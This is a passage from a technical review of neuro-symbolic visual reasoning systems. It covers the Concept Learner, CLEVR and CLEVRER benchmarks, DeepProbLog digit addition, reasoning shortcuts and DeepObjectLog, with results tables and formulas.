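The angle brackets stand for cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The constant γ sets the cut-off, τ sets how sharp it is, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts the result to a probability. With γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, a similarity of 0.9 gives a probability of 0.98, and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.05. Relations such as "left" work the same way, except that the system first joins the vectors of two objects.

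The executor passes these probabilities from one step to the next as a list called a soft set, or mask. Someone wrote an arithmetic version of each of the 13 operations, including these:

```
Filter(in, cube):   out_i = min(in_i, Pr[i is a cube])
Unique(in):         out_i = odds_i / Σ_j odds_j         odds_i = in_i / (1 − in_i)
Relate(in, left):   out_i = Σ_j in_j × Pr[i is left of j]
Count(in):          Σ_i in_i
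```

For the question "How many cubes are to the left of the red sphere?" and the five-block picture used earlier, made-up probabilities might give this trace:

| Step | Blue cube | Green cube | Yellow cylinder | Red sphere | Red cube |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Is it red? | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Is it a sphere? | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Filter: red sphere | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
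| Unique | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Relate: left | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Filter: cube | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The last row adds up to 1.99, and the correct answer is two. Suppose that early in training the system gave the green cube only a 0.60 chance of being a cube. The total would be 1.64, and training would raise that probability to reduce the error, adjusting both the vector for "cube" and the network that processes the picture. The system learns that the green object is a cube without a label for it, because the correct answer requires two cubes.

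For a scene S, a question Q and an answer A, training tries to make the right answer as probable as possible:

```
maximize over Θv, Θs:   E_P [ Pr( A = Executor(Perception(S; Θv), P) ) ]      P ~ Parser(Q; Θs)
```

Θv stands for the adjustable numbers in the visual part, Θs for those in the question parser, and P for a program that the parser proposes. Small changes to Θv change the answer's probability smoothly, because every step of the executor is ordinary arithmetic. Programs are different, since no program lies halfway between "left of the sphere" and "left of the cube". The parser therefore learns by REINFORCE, with a reward r of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

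```
gradient for Θs = E_P [ r × ∇ log Pr(P) ]
```

A wrong program can earn the reward by luck. If the same red block stands to the left of both the only sphere and the only cube, a program that finds the object left of the cube will correctly answer a question about the object left of the sphere. In one stage of training, Mao and colleagues search all the possible programs for a question and keep every one that gives the right answer, weighted by the probability the parser already assigns it. A program that is right by luck fails on some other pictures, so training on many pictures favors the correct program.

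The system needs the right programs to learn to recognize cubes, but it has to recognize cubes to check whether a program is right. Mao and colleagues solve this with a curriculum that begins with questions only about objects and their properties ("What is the shape of the red object?"), then adds relations, and finally uses the full range of CLEVR questions. The scenes also grow from three objects to ten. When the researchers presented scenes of every size from the start, the visual part never did better than guessing, and when they mixed easy and hard questions, the joint training didn't converge.

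### What the 10% comparison compares

Mao and colleagues compared their system with TbD and MAC, using all of CLEVR's training images and then 10% of them. They also built versions of both rivals that received the same object vectors as the Concept Learner, or that used object outlines to guide their attention:

| System | All training images | 10% of images |
|---|---:|---:|
| TbD | 99.1% | 54.2% |
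| TbD with object vectors | 84.1% | 52.6% |
| TbD with object outlines | 99.0% | 55.0% |
| MAC | 98.9% | 67.3% |
| MAC with object vectors | 79.5% | 51.2% |
| MAC with object outlines | 98.7% | 68.4% |
| Concept Learner | 99.2% | 98.9% |

A program that ignores the picture and always gives the most common answer for each type of question scores 42%, so TbD learned very little from the smaller set.

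*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018), which introduced MAC, reports a much better result for the model, 85.5% after training on 10% of CLEVR. Hudson and Manning sampled 10% of the questions, while Mao and colleagues sampled 10% of the images. CLEVR has about ten training questions per image, so both methods yield some 70,000 questions. But a tenth of the images is 7,000, whereas a random tenth of the questions includes at least one about any given image with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, and so covers about 45,000 images, more than six times as many.

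MAC's settings may have mattered as well. MAC has a gate that controls how much of each new result to keep, and the gate's starting value affects training. The value that worked best on the full dataset gave only 68.5% on the small one, suspiciously close to the 67.3% that Mao and colleagues found. Either the number of pictures or the gate could explain the discrepancy. Against MAC's score of 85.5%, the Concept Learner's lead shrinks from 32 points to 13. That is still a large lead, because the Concept Learner makes about one error for every thirteen that MAC makes.

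The Concept Learner trained on 5,000 images, but Mao and colleagues generated 20 questions for each. That made 100,000 questions, more than the 70,000 in a tenth of CLEVR. Many were easy questions written for the first two lessons, including a new type that the team added because CLEVR's own questions worked poorly for teaching relations. The detector had trained on another 4,000 images with a box around every object, so the whole system used 9,000 images, or 13% of CLEVR's training set. Removing ImageNet pretraining lowered accuracy by less than a point.

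Counts of images and questions leave out some of the help the system received. Mao and colleagues sorted the questions into lessons by the length of the true program behind each one, so the system used information about the programs even though it never saw them. They also gave it a list of concept words, each labeled as naming either a property of objects or a relation.

The executor probably contributed the most. MAC and TbD have to learn from examples how to count, compare and follow a relation, while the Concept Learner's executor can do all this before training. Mao and colleagues give the same explanation. The experiments with object vectors offer limited support for it. Having the objects already separated did not improve the rival networks' data efficiency, but MAC scored only 79.5% with object vectors even on the full dataset, so it was evidently bad at using them. Mao and colleagues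 themselves blame the design of the two networks. The versions with outlines are a fairer test because they lost almost no accuracy on the full dataset, and on the small one, outlines added about one point.

MAC also shows that structure can reduce the amount of data a network needs, even without symbols. It works through a question in twelve steps. At each step, it picks out some of the words, uses them to collect information from parts of the image, and adds the result to a running memory. Trained on Hudson and Manning's random tenth of the questions, the other networks they tested scored between 49% and 55%. When they merged MAC's record of what to do next with its record of what it had found, its accuracy with this smaller training set dropped by 20 points. Separating the two records, like using an executor, builds in a designer's idea about reasoning, but it doesn't restrict the network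 to CLEVR's list of operations.

The evidence for the Concept Learner is stronger on new combinations and concepts. Mao and colleagues trained systems on pictures without purple objects, then gave them 100 pictures that included some. The Concept Learner reached 93.9% accuracy, about five points more than IEP and six more than TbD. After training on small scenes and simple questions, it scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of every size, compared with 91.9% for TbD. In both tests, the systems that use explicit programs had question parsers trained on all of CLEVR, so the results measure how well they perceive scenes and execute programs, not how well they understand longer questions. On the swapped palettes, the Concept Learner scored 98.9% on condition B, but only with attribute operators that the team had pretrained and frozen. When it learned everything from condition A, it confused colour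 with shape, as NS-VQA had.

### Questions from people and pictures from cameras

The executor's advantage depends on questions that fit its operations. Johnson and colleagues also collected questions that people wrote freely about CLEVR's pictures, with about 18,000 for training. NS-VQA peaked at 67.8% on these, and additional written-out programs didn't raise its accuracy. MAC, trained first on ordinary CLEVR and then fine-tuned on the same human questions, reached 81.5%.

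People asked how many objects cast a shadow, whether a ball could balance on another object, or which block was closest to the front. MAC also got many of these questions wrong, and they made up about half its errors. But it could learn something about them from examples, whereas a fixed executor can't answer them until a programmer adds the operations they require. When Mao and colleagues moved their system to scenes from Minecraft, they had to write two new operations, one to find the closest or farthest object and one to check whether an object belongs to a group.

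In Minecraft, the Concept Learner scored 93.3% and NS-VQA 87.7%, even though NS-VQA had object labels and programs. When objects hide one another, a badly placed bounding box can get the wrong object's label. Mao and colleagues think these faulty labels caused errors in NS-VQA's scene parser.

Mao and colleagues tested their system on photographs using VQS, a set of questions about everyday pictures in which people marked the regions needed for each answer. The system trained on 63,509 images and chose among 18 possible answers. It also relied on outside resources, including a detector trained on COCO's labelled photographs, image features from ImageNet, and an existing grammar parser that helped turn questions into programs. It did about as well as MAC and a simple network that scores each combination of picture, question and answer, so it no longer had the advantage it showed on CLEVR.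 The trace of its steps was still useful for diagnosis. In one case, the trace showed that the system had answered a question about a cake correctly but had selected a dish in the image.

### Furniture with parts

Three years after NS-VQA, Hong, Yi and colleagues (2021) introduced a harder synthetic test, *PTR*. It contains about 70,000 rendered pictures of chairs, tables, beds, refrigerators and carts, with questions about their parts, such as how many legs a table has, whether a door is perpendicular to a chair's leg bars, or whether a tilted chair will fall over.

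NS-VQA led narrowly with 62.1%, followed by MDETR, a transformer with a built-in object detector, at 59.8% and MAC at 57.5%. People scored 84.8%. NS-VQA had extra supervision. It trained on outlines of objects and parts for a fifth of the training pictures (around 10,000), labels for their categories and colours, and 1,000 written-out programs. MDETR used boxes around the parts, with links between the boxes and the words in the questions. MAC trained with only the answers as supervision. When Hong and colleagues also gave MAC the part outlines and labels, its score rose to 58.9%.

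They then trained the systems on 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the pictures, reducing NS-VQA's outlines and programs by the same proportion. NS-VQA remained strong at every size. But LCGN, a graph network in which objects exchange information and which has no executor, also held up well, scoring about 49% with a tenth of the pictures and 55.4% with all of them. A small drop when data is scarce can mean that a model gains little from more data. A network that used Slot Attention to find the parts without labels scored 45.4% on the full dataset, lower than a plain network with no object structure.

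Accuracy also varied widely around the average, depending on the type of question. NS-VQA named objects correctly 96.7% of the time, well ahead of every other model. It scored 41.2% on whether an object was stable, which is lower than always giving the most common answer (43.5%) and far below LCGN's 60.7%. When Hong and colleagues replaced the detected parts with the true ones, including their categories and colours, NS-VQA answered the basic questions and the arithmetic perfectly but remained poor at geometry and physics. Stability depends on how all the parts of an object fit together. The network that filled in the "stable" column couldn't determine this, and its errors carried through to the executor's answers.

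### Colliding blocks

*CLEVRER* (2019) moved CLEVR's objects into video, where they slide into view and collide. It has four kinds of questions: descriptive (what happens), explanatory (which object or event was responsible), predictive (what will happen next) and counterfactual (what would have happened without a particular object). The paper also introduced NS-DR, a hybrid that combines the usual detector, question parser and executor with a network that predicts motion. NS-DR learned from 4,000 labelled video frames and 1,000 written-out programs.

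NS-DR did far better than pixel-level networks on everything except description. Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, then overtook it with a network that has no program or executor, so NS-DR's results no longer looked like proof that reasoning about causes needed symbols. Their model, Aloe, uses MONet, which learns from the frames alone to split each frame into eight object vectors. A transformer then receives the object vectors from 25 frames along with the words of the question. While it learns to answer, it is also trained to fill in hidden object vectors, which teaches it something about how objects move.

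| System | Labels used besides answers | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MAC, adapted to video | object outlines and properties | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| NS-DR (hybrid) | object labels, programs | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
| DCL (hybrid) | programs | 90.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 46.5% |
| Aloe | none | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |
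| Aloe with a grid of image features | none, but pretrained on CLEVR | 74.9% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 32.4% |

*Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021) introduces a hybrid called DCL. Like the Concept Learner, it learns properties and events by running programs, so it needs no labels for colours or collisions.

The last row is good evidence for the middle view, because objects clearly helped without having to be symbols. When Ding and colleagues replaced the object vectors with an ordinary grid of image features, accuracy fell by 19 to 43 points, depending on the type of question.

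Ding and colleagues report that Aloe matched the earlier best systems with 50% to 60% of the labelled videos. This is roughly right, but on counterfactual questions Aloe scored 37% with half the labels, above the video version of MAC but below NS-DR's 42%. It also trained on how objects move in all the videos, including those whose questions it never saw. Without that motion training it scored 13%, when guessing gives 10%. Aloe therefore needed fewer labels but no less video, and much of the reduction came from learning how unlabelled objects move.

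Ding and colleagues found a flaw in the counterfactual questions. Around 47% of them ask about removing an object that never touched anything, so removing it changes nothing. Of the rest, about 45% have the same answer whether or not the object is there. Fewer than 30% of the questions therefore require working out how events would have gone differently, and Aloe answered 59.8% of these correctly. This is much better than chance, but less impressive than its 75.6% on all the counterfactual questions.

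The team ran almost the same network, Aloe, on ACRE, a test in which the model sees which groups of objects light up a machine and must infer which objects turn it on. Aloe scored about 94%, and the best hybrid 67%. Moving NS-DR to a new task, by contrast, requires rewriting its executor and changing what its detector outputs. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a hybrid's steps are easier to inspect than a transformer's attention weights.

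*Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (2021) describes VRDP, a later hybrid that recovers a physical model of the moving objects from the video and the questions. The laws of motion it uses apply far beyond one benchmark, unlike a list of question types. The paper reports better data efficiency on reduced versions of CLEVRER. One version of VRDP finds objects with Slot Attention, so it needs no labelled boxes.

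### CLEVR after the contest

Ding and colleagues also tested their approach, a transformer over object vectors, on the original CLEVR. Given the true outlines of the objects, it answered 99.5% of the questions, close to NS-VQA's 99.8%. MAC's 79.5% with object vectors therefore reflects a weakness of MAC, not of object vectors in general. Training the transformer on a tenth of the images would have separated the value of having objects from the value of having an executor much better than the MAC experiment did.

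CLEVR scores are now too close to 100% to rank systems, but harder datasets derived from it are still useful for this. In tests by Kapl and colleagues in 2026, the larger networks correctly answered only about 55% of questions about new kinds of object after training on the hardest textured set, even with modern pretrained image features.

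## Learning the symbols without labelling them

Hybrids needed fewer questions and answers on CLEVR partly because they had other labels, such as NS-VQA's fully described images and the boxes that the Concept Learner's detector trained on. A hybrid that could learn all its symbols from final answers wouldn't need these labels. The rules of the task mostly determine whether a hybrid can do this, and some very simple rules make it impossible with any number of answers.

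### Adding digits without digit labels

The standard demonstration uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. A system sees two images and the total of their digits, but nobody tells it which digit either image shows. Robin Manhaeve and colleagues tackled this task with a programming language they introduced in *DeepProbLog* (2018). It extends ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities, by letting a neural network supply the probabilities. The program for addition is one line long:

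```
addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2
```

In words, images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z is their sum. The network reads each image and gives a probability to each of the ten digits. The logic then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that produce the observed total. Only two pairs produce a total of 1:

```
P(total = 1) = p1(0) × p2(1) + p1(1) × p2(0)
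```

Here p1(0) is the probability that the first image shows a 0. Suppose the network gives the first image 0.6 for "0" and 0.3 for "1", and the second image 0.2 for "0" and 0.7 for "1". The total of 1 then has a probability of 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.48. Training tries to raise this number, and the derivatives show how:

```
∂P/∂p1(0) = p2(1) = 0.7        ∂P/∂p1(1) = p2(0) = 0.2
```

Making the first image more likely to be a 0 helps more than making it more likely to be a 1, and training uses the chain rule to adjust the network's adjustable numbers accordingly. The pair (0, 1) accounts for 0.42 of the 0.48, or 87.5%, so this has the same effect as training the network on a label for the first image that reads "87.5% a 0, 12.5% a 1". The total and the rule of addition therefore provide a rough label for each digit.

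*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) compares this method with a plain convolutional network that looks at both images and picks one of the 19 possible totals:

| Training examples | Plain network | DeepProbLog |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The plain network has to learn to recognise about 100 pairs of digits, while DeepProbLog's network has to learn only ten digits. The 67.2% is an average over runs that differed widely (the standard deviation was 25 points), so 300 examples were sometimes far too few.

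The gap was larger for two-digit numbers. With 1,500 examples, DeepProbLog scored 87.2% and the plain network 1.3%. A digit reader trained only on single-digit sums scored 93.4% on the two-digit task without further training, after the programmer made a small change to the logic. Advocates of symbols promise this kind of reuse. But the programmer had given DeepProbLog two useful pieces of information: how to add, and that each image shows one digit, which the same network can read in any position.

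### Right answers from wrong symbols

Manhaeve and colleagues also tried a version with three images, in which the third digit is the sum of the first two and the network is given no numbers. The network quickly learned to call every image a 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 is always true. A strong penalty for using too few of the ten digits solved the problem. A medium penalty worked in only some runs, and a weak one had no effect.

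This is an example of a reasoning shortcut, a wrong assignment of symbols to images that still gives the right final answers in training. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out when shortcuts arise and how to count them. The simplest case is exclusive-or, a rule that returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose a network reads handwritten bits and calls every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0:

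| True bits | Right answer | Bits as the network reads them | System's answer |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

All the answers are right and all the symbols are wrong. More training examples can't help, because the table already contains every possible case.

To count shortcuts, let g stand for the true symbols in an image, β for the rule that turns symbols into an answer, and α for a way of reassigning the symbols:

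```
shortcuts = (number of α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1
```

The formula subtracts one because the correct assignment, which leaves every symbol unchanged, is not a shortcut. For exclusive-or, the overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) counts 16 reassignments of the four pairs of bits that preserve every answer, so there are 15 shortcuts. If the same network has to read each bit separately, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

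The formula also shows that shortcuts depend on four factors. A looser rule β allows more reassignments α, as does training data that leaves out some combinations g. The network's design limits which reassignments it can learn, and the training objective can exclude some by rewarding more than just correct answers.

Shortcuts do no harm if the network is only used for its original task, but they matter when its symbols are reused for another. A car that learns from the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" may label pedestrians as red lights and still stop correctly. If an engineer then moves the network to an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at pedestrians. The argument that symbols reduce the amount of data needed depends largely on reusing parts in new tasks, and a shortcut makes those parts unfit for reuse.

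Marconato and colleagues also found the problem in real driving scenes. Their data has four possible actions and 21 yes/no symbols, such as whether the road is clear. DeepProbLog trained on actions alone had an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 71.4% for actions but only 39.4% for symbols. Adding labels for the symbols raised the symbol score to 60.5% and lowered the action score to 68.2%.

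### Why addition works and exclusive-or doesn't

With addition, a network can work out the digits one after another. A total of 0 means both images show a 0. Once the network recognizes a 0, it can infer from a total of 1 that the other digit is a 1, and so on up to 9.

The overview gives a condition, due to Wang and colleagues, for tasks in which the same network reads each of k objects separately. Final answers are enough to learn the symbols if no two symbols give the same answer when repeated in all k positions. Addition meets this condition, since 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different totals. Exclusive-or on two bits does not, since 0, 0 and 1, 1 both give 0. With a third bit it does, because three 0s give 0 and three 1s give 1.

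Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments fit this condition. They trained three kinds of hybrid on three-bit exclusive-or and on digit addition, with every combination present in the training data, and kept 30 runs of each that fit the answers almost perfectly. Without restrictions on the network, all the exclusive-or runs learned shortcuts, as did 83% to 100% of the addition runs. When the design made the network read each symbol separately, none did. DeepProbLog's success at addition therefore depended on a person having already separated the digits.

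The shortcuts can return when the training data lacks some combinations of digits. In another experiment, the training data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. DeepProbLog scored 85.1% on the totals and 0.1% on the digits, even though it processed each digit separately.

Wang and colleagues' result also shows that learning symbols from answers can take many examples. If each answer depends on k objects, the number of examples needed to guarantee that at most a share ε of the symbols are wrong grows at least as fast as 1/ε^k. For ε = 0.1, that factor is 100 with two objects per answer and 10,000 with four. These are worst-case guarantees, and real tasks may need far fewer examples. But an answer that depends on many objects gives little information about any one of them.

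### What the remedies cost

Each way to prevent shortcuts acts on one of the four factors. Most of the reliable ones require labels or something similar:

| Remedy | What it requires | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols | In the worst case, labels for every combination | Cost |
| Label a few typical examples of each symbol | A handful of labels per symbol | Examples of one symbol must look alike to the network |
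| Train on a second task | A second answer for each example | Some pairs of tasks still allow shortcuts |
| Write more rules | An expert's time | Addition has no further rules to write |
| Read each object separately | Objects that are already apart | Leaves the swap in two-bit exclusive-or |
| Rebuild the image from the symbols | No labels | Leaves swaps |
| Reward use of all the symbols | No labels | No guarantee |

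Training on a well-chosen second task can greatly improve how well a system learns to recognize digits. In one of the 2023 experiments, DeepProbLog trained on only three different pairs of digits. Its score for recognizing the digits was 0% when it trained on sums, 37.6% when it trained on products, and 99.8% when it trained on both. But the overview shows that a shortcut can remain when the second task, added to sums, is to say which digit is larger.

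The Concept Learner probably benefited in the same way from CLEVR's mix of questions, because the answer to a question like "What colour is the cube?" is a colour label.

Training a network to rebuild the image from its symbols prevents it from using one symbol for two digits, because that symbol wouldn't determine which digit to draw. The network can still swap two symbols, because its decoder can learn to draw a 0 whenever the symbol is "1". *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) reaches the same conclusion mathematically. On the data with only 16 pairs, Marconato and colleagues tried rebuilding the image, rewarding the use of all the symbols, and adding symbol labels. No single remedy raised DeepProbLog's digit score above 0.1%, but all three together raised it to 96.2%.

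According to *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), remedies that don't use labels reduce the number of shortcuts but don't prevent them in every application, while dense labels can prevent them but are expensive. A cheaper precaution is to count a task's possible shortcuts before collecting any data, and the overview describes a program that estimates the number from the rules. A designer can also train several networks and check whether they agree on the symbols, because different runs often learn different shortcuts.

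### Finding the objects as well

Colamonaco, Debot and Marra (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision*, removed the requirement that someone cut the objects apart first. Their system, DeepObjectLog, receives a whole image and one answer. A version of Slot Attention divides the image into at most N slots. For each slot, one small network estimates the probability that it holds an object, and another gives a probability to each class. The logic then sums over every combination:

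```
P(y) = Σ over o, c of  P(y | o, c) × Π_i P(o_i) P(c_i)
```

The flag o_i is 1 if slot i holds an object, c_i is the object's class, and y is the answer. A decoder also rebuilds the image from the slots, so training rewards slots that account for both the image and the answer.

In the main test, each image contains up to three digits anywhere in the frame, and the only label is their total. The system isn't told how many digits there are. It trained on 30,000 images that covered 75% of the possible combinations:

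| System | Familiar combinations | New combinations | Four digits | Five digits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slot Attention with a plain classifier | 98.9% | 13.3% | 36.2% | 9.8% |
| Slots with a transformer | 95.2% | 52.3% | 50.1% | 18.4% |
| The same logic without slots | 90.7% | 35.8% | – | – |
| DeepObjectLog | 94.3% | 90.0% | 69.7% | 44.1% |

Neither slots nor logic alone did well on new combinations, which is good evidence that they work better together. But every system trained on the same images, so the results measure generalization and don't show that DeepObjectLog needs fewer examples. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small general-purpose model with no training on the task, scored 59.9% on the new combinations, but it was already dated by 2026 and is a weak stand-in for current vision-language models.

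DeepObjectLog was less accurate at reading the symbols than at giving the totals. It read every slot in an image correctly for only 65.5% of the new combinations, and in about a quarter of these images it got the total right despite misreading at least one slot. Some of these errors may be harmless, since overlooking a 0 doesn't change a sum. Without rebuilding the image, the share of fully correct readings on familiar combinations fell from 85.2% to 64.6%, while accuracy on the totals hardly changed.

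A second test, with playing cards, has a shortcut that no amount of data can remove. The images show one to four cards of five ranks, and the label is the type of hand, such as a pair. The rules depend only on whether cards match, so a system could swap the names of kings and queens without changing any answer. The five names can be assigned in 120 ways, all of which give the same answers. DeepObjectLog named 97.9% of the hands correctly but read all the cards correctly in only 32% of images. When Colamonaco and colleagues labelled the cards in 1% of the training images, about 200 pictures, it read all the cards correctly in 99.6% of images. The system had already learned to tell the ranks apart and needed the labels only to attach the right names.

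The symbols were useful even without the right names. DeepObjectLog had never trained on three of a kind, but when given a rule for that hand, it recognized 72% of examples, compared with under 1% for the version without slots. But on everyday photographs, DeepObjectLog was about as accurate as a plain classifier using DINOSAUR's slots.

### Seven hundred labelled images

If a few labels can prevent shortcuts, a designer might supply them from the start. In *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026) tested how few labels a system with two separate stages needs. The first stage divides an image into slots and splits each slot's vector into parts reserved for position, shape, colour, size, material and whether an object is present. It learns to rebuild all the training images, but has labels for only some of them. The second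 stage converts the slots into facts such as `color(obj_3, red)` and passes them to a program that learns rules.

On CLEVR, 1% of the labels means 700 fully described images out of 70,000. Each image contains three to ten objects, so that is still between 2,100 and 7,000 described objects.

| Share of images labelled | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 71.4% | 21.8% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
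| 5% | 80.8% | 44.5% | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| 15% | 84.1% | 78.7% | 97.4% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 93.1% | 91.4% | 98.8% | 96.8% |

Guessing would give 12.5% for colour, so the system learned little about colour from 700 images. NS-VQA filled in its table almost perfectly with 4,000 labelled images, close to the number used at the 5% level. But it also had object outlines, which may explain much of the difference. Learning from unlabelled images evidently didn't make up for the lack of outlines.

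Tiwari and colleagues also trained the system on pictures of skin lesions and tested it on a different collection. With 1% of the labels, it correctly classified 74.7% of the new lesions as malignant or benign, compared with 69.5% for a system based on DINOv2. They present this as evidence of data efficiency, but I hesitate to read much into it.

On the original collection, it scored 65.7%, compared with 81.5% for DINOv2. When its share of the labels rose from 1% to 15%, its accuracy on the new collection also fell to 64.0%, which is odd if it had learned the concepts from 1%.

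### Learning the rules too

So far, people have written the rules. A hybrid that learned the rules as well as the symbols would answer part of the objection that it needs less data because people built knowledge into it by hand.

One approach is to leave gaps in a program for the system to learn. Manhaeve and colleagues gave DeepProbLog a sorting program without the step that decides whether to swap two neighbouring numbers. After training on lists of two numbers, it sorted lists of 64 without a mistake. But the lists contained numbers rather than images, and the programmer had supplied every other step.

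Inductive logic programming searches for short logical rules that are true of the positive examples and false of the negative ones. Tiwari and colleagues used a system of this kind called Popper. With symbols learned from 1% of the labels, Popper found the rule "contains a yellow sphere". It needed labels for about 25% of the images to find a rule about a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. It still couldn't find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" at that level, but did at 75%, because colours and positions both had to be accurate.

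In a larger test, Popper learned from 5,000 images, using symbols from a network that had 15% of the labels. It earned a perfect score on three rules, including "contains a large red sphere". The network got the colour of one object in five wrong, so the score must mean that Popper found the right rule, not that the whole system classified every image correctly. Popper failed completely on "exactly two metal objects" and "all spheres are blue", even when it received the true table. A decision tree learned the metal-objects rule perfectly from the true table, but its score fell to 0.57 with the learned symbols. The language a system uses to express rules therefore limits what it can learn, just as a fixed vocabulary does.

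FFNSL, which Daniel Cunnington and colleagues introduced in 2021, passes the output of a pretrained network to a rule learner that tolerates errors. It did well with 1% of the training scenes, as the counting argument for small sets of rules would predict. But its network had already learned the symbols from labelled images, so the 1% includes only the examples used to learn rules. NEUMANN, a 2023 system by Hikaru Shindo and colleagues, also learns rules about objects that a pretrained network has found. Nuri Cingillioglu and Alessandra Russo's pix2rule (2021) instead trains perception and rules together, then converts the trained weights into logical rules. It faces a harder version of the shortcut problem, because a wrong rule can compensate for a wrong symbol.

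### The cost of considering every possibility

Learning symbols from answers requires a sum over every combination of symbols that might explain an answer, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If each slot may be empty or hold one of ten digits, three slots have 11³ = 1,331 combinations, six have about 1.8 million, and ten have about 26 billion. Colamonaco and colleagues measured how many batches of 64 images their system could process per second:

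| Maximum number of digits | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slots without logic | 24.0 | 12.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepObjectLog, exact | 16.5 | 7.7 | 1.7 | below 1 | below 1 |
| DeepObjectLog, approximate | 20.5 | 14.3 | 9.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

DeepProbLog and its successors reduce the work by compiling the logic into a circuit that computes repeated parts of the sum only once. DeepObjectLog already uses a fast version of this method and still has the slowdown shown in the table. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that exact inference is still intractable in the worst case.

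Some tasks have a structure that makes the sum much smaller. Two 15-digit numbers have 10^30 possible combinations of digits, but a program can add them column by column. Each column has 100 possible pairs of digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 cases, or 3,000 for all 15 columns. *DeepProofLog* (2025) uses this method for digit addition. It works because the previous columns affect the next one only through the carry. A scene in which any object may be related to any other has no such order.

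The approximate version of DeepObjectLog replaces the exact sum with a small neural network that imitates it. Colamonaco and colleagues trained this network on every possible combination of symbols, which would be impossible for 20 digits. They present it as a proof of concept and report its speed but not its accuracy. Other methods use fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth, or pick the single most plausible explanation of each answer. Both approaches avoid the full sum but get stuck more easily on poor solutions during training.

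NS-VQA and the two-stage system of Tiwari and colleagues avoid the sum by choosing one table before reasoning begins. Their reasoning takes little computation however many objects a scene contains. But a wrong answer gives the perception network no signal about which symbol to correct, so these systems have to learn their symbols from labels.

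## Hybrid systems on photographs and medical images

Photographs of kitchens and streets contain thousands of kinds of object, and their labels can't be taken from rendering software. The Concept Learner had no advantage over its rivals on such pictures. Since about 2022, many designers of hybrid systems have used pretrained models instead of training perception for each task. A language model writes a program that calls an object detector, a segmentation model or a vision-language model to get information from the image. These systems adapt to a new task with very few examples, but that doesn't mean they need less data overall.

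### Hybrids before pretrained perception

*Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) compared pixel-level models with the older kind of hybrid. The hybrid followed NS-VQA, but used a scene graph (a scene table that also lists relations) and parsed questions with a fine-tuned language model. Many of the questions came from GQA, a set of over 22 million computer-generated questions about the Visual Genome photographs.

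The hybrid was less accurate than the best pixel-level model on ordinary GQA questions, but its accuracy barely changed on versions with one object swapped for another. The hybrid went from 74.3% to 74.1%, while the pixel-level model fell from 89.1% to 73.3%.

The hybrid also adapted faster to new wording. Zhu and colleagues reworded questions about groups of photographs, for example by changing "at least" to "no less than", and then added one to five examples of the new wording to the full original training set. The hybrid improved quickly and the pixel-level model, VisualBERT, improved slowly. Because the training set still included all the original examples, this result doesn't show that hybrids can learn from a handful of examples alone. The pictures also hadn't changed, so only the hybrid's language model had anything to learn.

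The hybrid did poorly on new pictures. After training on GQA, it answered 60.1% of GQA's open questions correctly but only 8.3% of those in VQA, a collection of questions written by people. The accuracy of LXMERT, a pixel-level model, fell only from 81.8% to 78.7%. For about 80% of the open VQA questions, the hybrid's program searched for an object that was missing from the scene graph, such as a mattress when the graph had only a "bed".

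### One program, line by line

Gupta and Kembhavi (2022), in *Visual Programming*, built a system called VisProg without task-specific training. They gave GPT-3 a few example instructions, each with a matching program, and it wrote programs for new instructions. VisProg answered questions about single photographs, compared pairs of photographs, labelled objects using factual knowledge and edited images.

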